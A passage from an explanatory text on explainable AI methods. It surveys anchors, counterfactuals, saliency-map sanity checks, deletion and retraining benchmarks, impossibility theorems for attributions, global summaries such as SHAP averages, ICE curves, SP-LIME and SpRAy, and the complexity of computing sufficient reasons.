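A list of coefficients doesn't show which other inputs it applies to. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), who had also developed LIME, proposed explaining a prediction with an if-then rule instead. An *anchor* is a condition under which the prediction stays the same, with high probability, when the other features change. It resembles the sufficient reasons described at the start, but allows a few exceptions.

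For the applicant (1,1,0), the rule "steady income" covers half of all applicants, and the network approves 75% of that half. Adding "clean record" raises precision to 100% but reduces coverage to a quarter. In a user study, people who saw anchors predicted a model's behaviour on new cases more precisely, and with less effort, than people who saw linear explanations.

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a small change to the input that would have led to a different output. For example, the applicant (1,1,0) would have been refused without her steady income. The LORE method fits a decision tree around the input and derives rules and counterfactuals from the tree.

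Counterfactuals are particularly useful to people who have been turned down. The applicant (1,0,0), for example, has only a steady income. Her SHAP values are 1/6 for income and −1/3 each for her payment record and her lack of collateral. These values show that both counted against her, but not whether she needs to fix one or both. The counterfactuals show that fixing either would be enough, but not which is easier for her to change. Collateral may be much quicker to obtain than a clean payment record.

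## How can one tell whether a local explanation is right?

Unlike a prediction, an attribution has no true label we can compare it with. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that if we knew what mattered to the network, we wouldn't need to estimate it.

Comparing methods doesn't show whether an explanation is right either. For the loan applicant (1,1,0), the lack of collateral contributes 0 according to gradient × input, −1/6 according to SHAP, and −1 according to integrated gradients with three yeses as the baseline. All three numbers are correct, but they measure different things.

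A convincing picture is weak evidence, too, that an explanation is right. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a neural network. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to the detector's output. Someone who sees a map highlight the outline of a bird may therefore conclude that the network recognised the bird, when the map shows little more than where the bird's edges are.

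Researchers test an attribution by checking what should follow if it is right. For example, the attribution should change if the network changes, and removing the features it highlights should affect the output.

### Randomising the network

Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one block at a time from the output to the input, recomputing the saliency map after each step. By the end the network had lost everything it had learned, so a map that describes what it learned should look completely different.

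Randomizing the network's weights changed the maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM but hardly changed those from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, even when every weight was random.

In the maps from gradient × input and integrated gradients, the bird in the test photograph stayed visible after several blocks had become random, but the signs of the attributions were scrambled almost immediately. The bird stayed visible because these methods multiply by the input. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 5 and 5. If the trained network's slopes are 2, −1, 1 and −2, the map is 0, 0, 5, −10. If the random network's slopes are −1, 3, −2 and 1, the map is 0, 0, −10, 5. The last two attributions have switched sign, but a heat map of absolute values highlights the same two pixels in both cases.

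In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can't have learned what a handwritten 0 looks like. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the weight test with eight methods and found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified, including DeepLIFT, responded to the random weights.

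These tests can rule a method out, but they are easy to pass. A method that gave each pixel a random number calculated from the weights would pass, because its maps would change whenever the weights did. A failure, in turn, may not be entirely due to the method, because part of what a map shows comes from the network's architecture rather than its training. Adebayo and colleagues show that even a single convolutional layer with a random filter produces gradient maps full of edges, since the slope at a pixel depends on which nearby units are on, and that pattern changes at an edge.

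### Deleting and inserting pixels

The next test is whether the highlighted pixels matter to the output. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, removed pixels from a photograph in decreasing order of importance and recorded the probability of the predicted class as they did so. If the map is good, the probability should fall quickly, so the area under the resulting *deletion curve* should be small.

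Suppose the probability starts at 0.9, and we remove a quarter of the pixels at a time. With one map it falls to 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, which gives an area of about 0.24. With another it falls to 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, which gives an area of about 0.54. The first map was better at finding pixels the network needs. For the *insertion curve*, we instead add pixels to an empty or blurred image, starting with the most important, and a large area is good.

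Unlike a comparison with outlines drawn by people, these curves don't penalise a map for highlighting something outside the object, such as the road beneath a car, if the network relies on it.

However, removing pixels also adds something to the image. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval patch of photograph on a plain background, which a classifier might take for a balloon. They reduced this problem for insertion by starting from a blurred image. For deletion, they still replaced pixels with a constant colour, because networks are good at filling in small blurred areas.

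To measure how serious the problem is, Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a standard network, ResNet-50, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But a new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to classify them was still there. The first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on images like these. A steep deletion curve may therefore show only that the damaged images differ from the training images.

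### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed *remove and retrain* (ROAR). For each attribution method, they ranked the pixels of every training and test image and replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour. They then trained five new networks from scratch on each modified dataset. If a method finds the informative pixels, the new networks should do badly.

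They first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, using the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy dropped quickly even though the first features removed were useless, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features were removed, which correctly showed that the ranking was bad.

Surprisingly, on three large datasets of photographs, the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random choice of pixels. Applying SmoothGrad to them didn't help, but two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. One squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

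This is weaker evidence against the most popular methods than it seemed for some years, partly because ROAR tests a different network from the one we wanted to explain. Suppose a bank's network receives both collateral and home ownership, which always coincide, but uses only collateral. A correct attribution highlights collateral. If we remove collateral and retrain, the new network will use home ownership and lose no accuracy, so the correct attribution gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the issue and suggest looking for a sudden drop in accuracy once all the duplicates are gone. It is hard to know how much this matters for photographs, where neighbouring pixels largely duplicate each other.

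### The shape of the hole

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) identifies another problem with ROAR. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution method highlights the object, so ROAR blanks it out. The retrained network can then solve the task perfectly from the position of the blank patch. Accuracy doesn't fall, so a perfect attribution gets the worst possible score.

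They describe this using *mutual information*, written I, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the mask of removed pixels, and x′ the image after removal. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right, the information about the class in the remaining pixels, is what we want to measure. The second is the information about the class in the mask's shape, and the third is the information the mask would still add once the damaged image is known.

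In the left–right example, the remaining pixels contain no information about the class and the mask contains one bit. If the blank patch is visible, the image reveals the mask, so the third term is 0 and the total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If we could fill in the patch so well that nobody could tell where it had been, the third term would be 1 and the total would be 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, which is correct.

Rong and colleagues' own test, *remove and debias* (ROAD), therefore fills in the missing pixels from their neighbours and adds a little noise. This made the results more consistent, whereas previously a method's rank could depend on whether one removed the most or the least important pixels first. The filled-in images also look more natural, so the researchers could skip the retraining without significantly changing the results, which cut computation by up to 99%.

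*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAD, like ROAR, has a persistent bias related to how blurry a map is. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had found a similar effect. In its ROAR test, two methods with smooth maps, one of them Grad-CAM, did slightly better than the paper's own method, but smoothing that method's maps removed the difference. Smoothing adds no information about the network, so at least part of the original difference came from how smooth the maps were.

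### A test on breast scans

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, examined whether these problems change which explanation method scores best. They used a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, and computed deletion curves with four ways of removing a patch. Three replace the patch with black, white or the darkest value in the scan. The fourth, *attention masking*, stops the transformer from taking in any information from the patch, so it needs no replacement colour.

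The table shows the area under the deletion curve for a random ranking and three of the methods. A smaller area is better. Gradient attention rollout combines attention weights with gradients across layers.

| Method | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
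| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, someone could reasonably conclude that none of the methods works, since all the scores are close to random and HiResCAM's is slightly worse. With attention masking, all three are clearly better than random. The top two methods also swap places depending on the replacement, although the differences between them are well within the margin of error. HiResCAM does worse than Grad-CAM in every column, even though Draelos and Carin designed it to be more faithful. (Their proof doesn't cover this kind of network.)

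Other choices also affect how the methods rank. Gradient attention rollout is ahead if we count only the first 30% of the deletion curve, and Grad-CAM is ahead on insertion. Some attention methods produce one map for all classes, so Poolpol and colleagues averaged each gradient method's maps over the three classes to make the comparison fair. Grad-CAM's area then rose from 0.336 to 0.475, making it the worst of the methods and close to random.

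Two methods can have similar scores and still give different explanations. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout scored similarly but produced noticeably different maps for scans without a lesion, so a radiologist would have no good way to choose between them.

The ranking may not carry over to other networks, because it comes from one task with 116 test scans and a classifier that was only 57% accurate. But rankings for other networks probably also depend on the choice of test. Rong and colleagues cite a 2020 comparison by Tomsett and colleagues that found "alarmingly low" agreement between tests of this kind on ordinary photographs.

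### Do attributions help people?

We could avoid the question of faithfulness by asking whether people do better with an explanation than without one. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, from the US Food and Drug Administration, propose this as the last of four checks for medical devices:

- consistency, whether similar inputs get similar explanations;
- plausibility, whether the explanation matches what an expert would point to;
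- fidelity, whether it matches how the model works;
- usefulness, whether it helps a doctor do the task.

Their trial of two methods related to Grad-CAM on synthetic mammograms shows why consistency comes first. Changing the X-ray dose or rotating the image noticeably changed the heat maps, although the detector's accuracy stayed stable.

The order of the next two checks, plausibility and then fidelity, is harder to defend. Suppose a classifier recognises sick patients from text in the background of their scans. Lago and colleagues note that a map highlighting the text would be faithful but implausible. If a method must pass the plausibility check first, this map might never reach a doctor, even though it would reveal the classifier's flaw.

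Studies with people have given mixed results. In the husky experiment, LIME helped students notice that a classifier relied on snow, but the researchers had built this obvious flaw into the classifier. In the study of anchors, people predicted a model's behaviour better from rules than from linear attributions. Lago and colleagues describe a study by Li Fuxin and colleagues in which participants answered questions about an image classifier. Heat maps didn't change how long they took. They took 140% longer with a more detailed explanation, a graph showing several combinations of image regions, but an interactive version cut response times by 30% and raised accuracy by 30%. Lago and colleagues also cite studies in which biased explanations from AI models reduced doctors' diagnostic accuracy.

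Predicting a model's behaviour is harder than spotting snow, because it requires knowing what would happen if the input were different. People often use attributions to make such predictions. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the outcome, and so could perhaps be dropped. They prove that this kind of inference is unreliable.

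### A theorem about nearby behaviour

The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline (or its average output, if the baseline is a set of inputs). A method is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

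Suppose a bank's score depends only on income. The applicant's income is 1 on some scale, and the baseline is 0. Here are three possible models.

| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 1 | Attribution | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rises to 2 at an income of 0.5, then falls | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Rises to 1 at an income of 0.5, then stays flat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Completeness requires an attribution of 1 − 0 = 1 in every case. But if the applicant earns a little more, her score goes up under the first model, down under the second, and stays the same under the third, and she can't tell from the attribution which will happen. Adding more features doesn't help, because by linearity income gets the same attribution in a larger model that ignores the other features.

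Conversely, two models can be identical for every income near 1 and still give income different attributions, because they differ at the baseline.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as a *hypothesis test*, in which the user sees only the attributions and must decide between two claims, such as "earning more raises the score" and "earning more lowers it". Let r be the probability that the user answers "lowers" on seeing an attribution of 1. If both models receive that attribution, the user is right about the first model, where earning more raises the score, with probability 1 − r, and about the second, where earning more lowers it, with probability r.

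*Specificity* is the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models for which the first claim is true, and *sensitivity* is the same for the second claim. Specificity is therefore at most 1 − r and sensitivity at most r, so

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already meets this limit. No way of reading the attributions can guarantee anything better.

The general theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the input and that the baseline extends beyond the neighbourhood we are asking about. It also assumes that the set of possible models includes ones that behave in any chosen way inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. The theorem applies to ReLU networks of reasonable size, but not to the loan network with three yes/no answers, because its inputs can't vary continuously.

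The proof concerns guarantees for every possible model, and trained networks might be easier to explain correctly than the models it uses. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tables of data, including credit approvals and the ages of shellfish, and three sets of small images. They trained ten networks on each, picked 20 test inputs, and moved individual features up and down by up to 10% of their range. This showed whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the feature had much effect. They then tried to infer both from the attributions.

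SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but on images they were no better than guessing either. (The image experiments asked about single pixels, which is a question few people would put to an image classifier.)

The theorem doesn't show that SHAP or integrated gradients miscalculate. An attribution of 1 correctly describes how the applicant compares with the baseline in all three income models. The mistake is to read it as predicting how the output would change if the input changed. The theorem doesn't rule out such predictions in every case. For linear models, attributions do show how the output would change, and for small enough changes the gradient does so for any model that has a gradient at that input.

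### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues' remedy is to decide what we want to know and then run the network on changed inputs until we find out. To test whether a feature matters, we draw n random values for it from the range of interest and see whether the output moves. If the feature has no effect, this procedure never reports one. If it has an effect of at least ε, we detect it with probability

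1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

where δ is the width of the range and L is the most that the output can change per unit of change in the feature. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs are enough for a probability of 92%.

The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features we change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels under a watermark on an X-ray, the same settings require about 20,000 runs. That is still feasible for many networks, but testing every combination of pixels in a photograph is not. We therefore have to choose what to test, and we can at least use attributions to find candidates.

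*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) uses attributions in this way. In its system, a language model drafts an explanation of another model's decision with the help of SHAP and similar tools. It then splits the draft into separate claims and tests the doubtful ones by editing the input and running the other model again. For example, to test the claim that a game-playing agent acted as it did because of nearby iron, the system removes the iron and checks whether the action changes.

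The explanations were scored by how well a second language model could use them to predict what the agent would do in altered situations. Its predictions were right 46% of the time with the new system's explanations and 20% with the best alternative, a dashboard showing the tools' raw outputs. When the language model writing the explanation reflected on its draft without running any tests, the figure was 18%. The comparison favours the new system somewhat, because the scoring, like the system itself, edits situations and runs the agent. Still, the results suggest that checking claims against the agent's behaviour improves an explanation more than rethinking the wording does.

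### Rankings that change with retraining

Querying a network shows how that particular network behaves. If the bank retrains it next month on the same data, the new version may rely on different features.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, study this for rankings of features by their overall importance, such as the average size of their SHAP values over a dataset. They prove that when features are correlated, no ranking can have all three of these properties:

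- faithful: it matches the importance of the features in each model;
- stable: it stays the same when we retrain the model;
- complete: it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

("Complete" has a different meaning here from the one in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, where it concerns what the attributions add up to.)

To prove this, suppose income and debt-to-income ratio are so closely related that a model can use either. Then some training runs produce a model that relies more on income, and others produce an equally good one that relies more on the ratio. A complete ranking has to put one feature above the other. If the ranking is stable, it puts the same feature higher for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of the models.

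Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The central theorem assumes only that such a pair of models exists, while their numerical estimates for particular types of model rest on further assumptions. Writing the proof in Lean exposed two inconsistencies in their original assumptions.

The problem seems to be common in practice. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings. A suggested remedy is to train at least 25 models and average the results, which brings the rate of reversals below 1%. Interchangeable features then tie, so the ranking is no longer complete.

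If two networks rely on different features, correct explanations of them should differ. A customer who was refused a loan needs an explanation of the network used to decide her application, not of the average of 25 others. Stability across networks does matter, however, for claims about the world, such as "income is the main cause of default", which people often draw from a single model's attributions.

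### Dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. They had deliberately left out a correction for the number of tests. If we run 1,000 tests on pure noise, each with a 5% false positive rate, we should expect about 50 false positives.

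*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on explaining networks has the same problem in a more serious form. One example is saliency maps that barely change when a network's weights are replaced with random ones. Another comes from running 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT language model with random weights. Some of the model's activations still correlate with whether a review is positive, and a linear probe can predict this to some extent. A standard statistical correction would remove the correlations but not necessarily the probe's success, because even random weights preserve some information about the words in a sentence.

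The paper therefore recommends comparing every finding with the result of the same analysis on randomised networks. If an effect is stronger in the trained network than in each of 20 randomised ones, the chance of this happening by luck is 1 in 21, or just under 5%.

The paper also proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state in advance which questions the explanation should answer, what form it may take, and how they will measure its errors. They would then report how large the remaining errors are and how much the explanation varies with the data and the random seed, as they would for a clinical trial. The paper exempts exploratory work, which aims to find hypotheses rather than test them.

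Better statistics would make many published explanations easier to judge, but the paper raises a deeper problem. Several incompatible explanations may fit a network equally well, in which case more data won't decide between them. For example, the approval of the loan applicant (1,1,1) has three sufficient reasons. A method that reports only one of them chooses arbitrarily, and the paper recommends reporting all of them in such cases.

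## Can local explanations be combined into a global one, and which kind is harder to compute?

The simplest way to build a global explanation from local ones is to average them. A plain average of SHAP values doesn't work, because positive and negative values cancel. In the loan network, income has a positive SHAP value for the four kinds of applicant with a steady income and a negative one for the other four, and the average over all eight is zero. The usual summary therefore averages the sizes of the values and ignores their signs:

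importance of feature i = average of |φᵢ(x)| over the inputs x.

For income, four of the values have size 1/6 and four have size 1/3, so its importance is 0.25. Payment record and collateral have the same importance.

This average mixes how strongly a feature acts with how often it acts. A feature has an importance of 0.1 if it moves everyone's score by 0.1, or if it moves one person's score in a hundred by 10 and doesn't affect the others. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, found this mixing in a model that predicts the risk of death from 79 features of 14,407 people. (The model was an ensemble of trees, but the averaging works the same way for networks.) Some features with low overall importance, including medical test results, strongly affected the predictions for a few people. The paper's *summary plots* keep these rare effects visible by drawing one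 dot per person for each feature instead of a single bar.

People also use the averages to decide which features to discard. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that a model can depend on a feature even when its average is exactly zero. In their example, all the data lie on a ring, and the model's output there depends on both coordinates. But the common version of SHAP fills in absent features independently of the known ones, so it also runs the model on points off the ring. By choosing the model's outputs at those points, they made the first coordinate's SHAP value zero everywhere on the ring.

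To fix this, they shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the SHAP values, so that the average also covers the unusual combinations. They prove that a small average then means the model can do without the feature.

### Permutation importance

*Permutation importance* also shuffles the data, but only one column at a time, and measures how much the model's error rises. If we shuffle income among the eight kinds of loan applicant, on average half of them get a different value. That changes the decision for half of those applicants, so about a quarter of all decisions change.

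Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, warn that permutation importance misleads when features are correlated. If a model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women, and its outputs for those men are guesses. To measure the effect, they generated data from a known formula with ten features. The first five each had a weight of 1, and the ninth had a weight of 1.2. When the first two features were strongly correlated, permutation importance ranked them above the other three with the same weight, and often above the ninth. This happened for neural networks and random forests, but not for linear models, which continue in a straight line where there is no data.

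The two groups disagree about shuffling because they are worried about different mistakes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend it because it exposes any dependence the model has, which helps them be sure that a feature with a low score is unimportant. Hooker and Mentch advise against it because it can produce misleadingly high scores by exposing dependence on combinations of feature values that never occur. They recommend removing the feature and retraining, shuffling it only among similar cases, or distilling the model into a simpler one.

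### What an average hides

A *partial dependence curve* shows how the average output changes as we vary one feature. To find its height at a value v, we set feature j to v for every input in the data and average the model's outputs:

PDⱼ(v) = (1/N) · Σᵢ f(xᵢ with feature j set to v).

Suppose the model is f = x₁ · x₂, where x₁ varies evenly from −1 to 1 and x₂ is either +1 or −1, equally often. The output rises with x₁ at a slope of 1 when x₂ is +1 and falls at the same rate when x₂ is −1. The partial dependence curve for x₁ averages these two lines, so it is flat at zero, although x₁ affects the output for every input. The first-order Sobol index for x₁ is also zero.

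Mean absolute SHAP does better here. The SHAP value of x₁ is x₁x₂/2, and its absolute value averages 0.25, which shows that x₁ matters. The average doesn't show that raising x₁ increases the output in half the cases and decreases it in the other half.

*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) gives a very similar example and proposes drawing an *individual conditional expectation* (ICE) curve for each input instead of the average of these curves. In a model of house prices in Boston, the average curve for the age of the homes was nearly flat. Colouring the individual curves by number of rooms showed that predicted prices tended to rise with age in areas with larger homes and fall in areas with smaller ones.

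With dozens of features and thousands of inputs, nobody can look at every curve. Several methods are therefore meant to reduce the number of local explanations while keeping the differences between them.

### Choosing cases to show

SP-LIME, which *Why Should I Trust You?* introduced together with LIME, selects a few predictions for a person to inspect. It gives each feature j an importance Iⱼ, the square root of the sum of its absolute LIME coefficients over all the predictions. It then looks for the set of predictions whose explanations together cover the features with the greatest total importance.

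Suppose three explanations use the features {income, record}, {income, record} and {collateral}, all with coefficients of 1. Income and record each have an importance of √2 ≈ 1.41, and collateral has an importance of 1. SP-LIME first picks one of the two identical explanations, which covers a total importance of 2.83. It then picks the third explanation, which adds 1, because the duplicate would add nothing. Finding the best set is NP-hard in general, but always adding the explanation with the largest gain achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

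*Why Should I Trust You?* tested this on two classifiers that sort texts into Christian and atheist. The first was 94.0% accurate on its own test set but only 57.3% accurate on websites from elsewhere, because it relied on cues such as the word "Posting" in message headers. The second, trained on cleaned data, scored 88.6% and 69.0%. People recruited online, with no expertise in machine learning, saw explanations of six texts and chose which classifier would work better in the real world. They did much better when SP-LIME selected the texts than when the texts were random.

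*Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues, 2019) presents *GAM* (Global Attribution Mapping), which also reports how many inputs each explanation represents. GAM ignores the signs in each attribution and converts the values into percentages. It compares attributions by how differently they rank the features, giving more weight to the important ones. It sorts the attributions into K groups and uses the most central member of each group to represent it.

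One test of GAM used a network trained on data in which only feature A was informative for half the cases and only feature B for the other half. From LIME's attributions for 2,000 test cases, GAM formed one group of 953, in which A had 93% of the importance, and another of 1,047, in which B had 95%. When A was the informative feature in 75% of cases, the groups had 1,436 and 564 members. Both splits are close to the true proportions. But the result depends on the local method. With integrated gradients, the groups had 610 and 1,390 members, which fits neither dataset, and their sizes varied greatly with the baseline. In a survey, 55 credit-modelling practitioners were split about evenly between preferring GAM, preferring SP-LIME and having no preference.

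Neither GAM nor SP-LIME would reveal the pattern in f = x₁ · x₂. The two features always have SHAP values of equal size, so GAM would put every input in one group with 50% for each feature. In SP-LIME, a second case would add no coverage once the first case's explanation included both features, even if the second had the opposite slope. Both methods preserve differences in which features matter, but they lose differences in the direction of those features' effects.

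### Clustering saliency maps

For images, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced *spectral relevance analysis* (SpRAy). (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was in fact watching its trainer's reactions.) SpRAy works as follows:

1. Compute a saliency map for every image of interest, using layer-wise relevance propagation.
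2. Shrink the maps to a common, small size.
3. Group similar maps by spectral clustering, which links each map to its nearest neighbours and looks for groups with few links between them.
4. Use the *eigengap*, a jump in a list of numbers that the clustering produces, to judge whether the groups are clearly separate. A person then inspects them.

SpRAy found four groups for photographs of horses. The classifier relied on the horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and other surroundings in another, and on a source tag in the remaining two. The tag appeared in the corner of about a fifth of the horse photographs. Cutting it out greatly weakened the "horse" prediction, and pasting it onto a photograph of a car changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

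This classifier was an older type called a Fisher vector model, not a neural network. A neural network trained for the same task didn't rely on the tag, but SpRAy showed that it used a different shortcut. It recognised some aeroplanes by the padding added at the edges to make the images square. In aeroplane images, this padding was mostly plain blue, and changing it strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they looked through the maps themselves.

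The source tag formed two groups because it appeared in different places in portrait and landscape photographs. SpRAy compares maps position by position, so it would probably have more trouble with a shortcut that can appear anywhere in the image. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends the method to larger datasets, and *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applies it to brain scans.

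### Keeping a few local models

A local surrogate can also predict the network's output, so we can check how many inputs it describes well. *EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) generates several hundred local models and keeps only a handful. For f = x₁ · x₂, the two models "output = x₁" and "output = −x₁" would be enough. Each is exact for half the inputs, and together they preserve the opposite effects of x₁ that cancel out in the average.

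One version of the method maximises *coverage*, the share of inputs for which at least one chosen model comes within a set error of the network. Another minimises the average error when each input uses its best model, and a third balances the two aims. All three add one model at a time, always the one that most improves the result. With five models, this procedure guarantees at least 67% of the best possible coverage, and in the experiments it came close to the best.

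Seppäläinen and colleagues tested the method on twelve datasets, using a neural network as the original model for four of them. On the datasets for which they show results, five models approximated the original on new inputs about as well as 500 local explanations did, and sometimes better. Keeping more than five helped little.

Matching 500 local explanations is a modest standard if those explanations are poor. On the Adult census dataset, where the original model was a neural network, a single linear model had a lower average error on new inputs than the full set of local models, but it came within the error tolerance for only about 60% of cases.

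ExplainReduce also doesn't give a rule for when to use each chosen model. For a new input, it finds the most similar training example and uses that example's model. With f = x₁ · x₂, a reader would have to work out that the sign of x₂ determines which of the two models to use.

Any such summary also inherits the faults of the local explanations. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) consider a model that uses x₁ and x₂ when x₆ is negative and x₃ and x₄ when it is positive. SHAP can credit x₃ even when x₆ is negative, because it averages over cases where x₆ is still unknown. Amoukou and Brunel therefore start from a global method. They measure how much worse each prediction gets without a given feature, group inputs with similar results, and average within each group. But this requires training another model for every feature, and it compares predictions with the true outcomes.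 The result may therefore be a better guide to which features are needed to predict the outcomes than to which features a particular network uses.

### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

None of these summaries has an exact relation to the network's behaviour on every input. Bassan and colleagues prove that there is such a relation for explanations that consist of sets of features. They define them for classifiers with yes/no inputs:

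- A *local sufficient reason* for an input x is, as before, a set of features whose values in x guarantee the decision, though it need not be minimal.
- A *local contrastive reason* for x is a set of features that can change the decision if we change their values and leave the others alone.
- A *global sufficient reason* is a set of features that is a local sufficient reason for every input.

A global sufficient reason names features but not their values. It tells us what we need to know about an applicant to determine the decision, but not what the decision will be. (*On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* (2025) uses the same term for something else, a condition that guarantees one particular class, such as "steady income and clean record" for approval.)

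A *minimum hitting set* of the local contrastive reasons of all possible inputs is a smallest set of features that includes at least one from each reason. The theorem is that this set is also a smallest global sufficient reason.

To see why, suppose a set S contains no feature from one of the contrastive reasons. Then we can change somebody's decision without changing any feature in S, so S isn't globally sufficient. Conversely, if S isn't globally sufficient, somebody's decision can change while the features in S stay fixed. The features that changed form a contrastive reason that has no feature in S.

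In the loan network, the applicant (1,1,0) loses the loan if either her income or her payment record changes, so each is a contrastive reason on its own. For (1,0,1), income and collateral are each contrastive reasons on their own. A hitting set must therefore contain all three inputs, which agrees with the earlier finding that no two of them determine every decision.

The theorem also holds with sufficient and contrastive reasons swapped. The smallest set that hits every local sufficient reason is a smallest *global contrastive reason*, a set of features that can change the decision for every input. Every local sufficient reason in the loan network contains at least two features, so any two features hit them all. We can therefore reverse any applicant's decision by setting any two answers both to yes or both to no.

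There can be many minimal local sufficient reasons but only one minimal global one. For the bank that asks thirty questions and requires fifteen yeses, each of the 155 million plain rules is an equally short reason to approve an applicant with thirty yeses. The global reason is unique because, if changing several features together changes a decision, changing them one at a time must change it at some step. The minimal global sufficient reason therefore consists of exactly those features that can change the decision on their own for at least one input. (The paper illustrates the theorem with the contrastive reasons {1,2}, {2,3,4} and {4,5,6}, and gives {2,4} as the answer. But {1,4} hits all three as well, so no actual classifier can have exactly this list.)

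### Which kind is harder to compute?

Bassan and colleagues compare how hard it is to compute local and global explanations exactly. In the table, "easy" means the running time grows polynomially with the model's size. "Hard" means NP-complete or coNP-complete, so every known algorithm can take exponentially long. "Very hard" problems are believed to need exponentially many steps even with a tool that solves any "hard" problem in one step. Each cell gives the local task first and the global one second.

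| Task | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether a set of features is sufficient | easy / hard | easy / easy | hard / hard |
| Find a smallest sufficient set | easy / hard | hard / easy | very hard / hard |
| Check whether a feature is necessary | easy / easy | easy / easy | easy / hard |
| Check whether a feature is redundant | hard / hard | hard / easy | very hard / hard |

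For linear models, local explanations are easier to compute than global ones. To explain one applicant's decision, we can sort her answers by how much each contributes to it, and keep the largest until the rest could no longer change the decision. A global explanation is harder to compute because we have to consider every possible total. Suppose the weights are 4, 4, 4 and 1. The first three inputs add up to 0, 4, 8 or 12. If the threshold is 5.5, the last input never matters, but if it is 4.5, the last input can raise a total of 4 past it. With thirty inputs that all have different weights, the other 29 could have about half a billion totals.

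For neural networks, the smallest sufficient set of features is harder to find locally than globally. To find the global set, we can start with all the features and try to remove each one in turn. Only one minimal global set exists, so the order doesn't matter, and thirty features need thirty checks. Each check is a hard problem, but existing verification tools can sometimes solve it. Locally, the same procedure finds a minimal set, but a different order might have led to a smaller one. Finding the smallest therefore means checking exponentially many sets in the worst case.

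For necessary features, by contrast, the global check is harder than the local one. A feature is necessary for an input if every sufficient reason for that input includes it, or equivalently, if changing that feature alone changes the decision. We can test this by running the network twice. A globally necessary feature has to pass this test for every possible input, which is hard to confirm.

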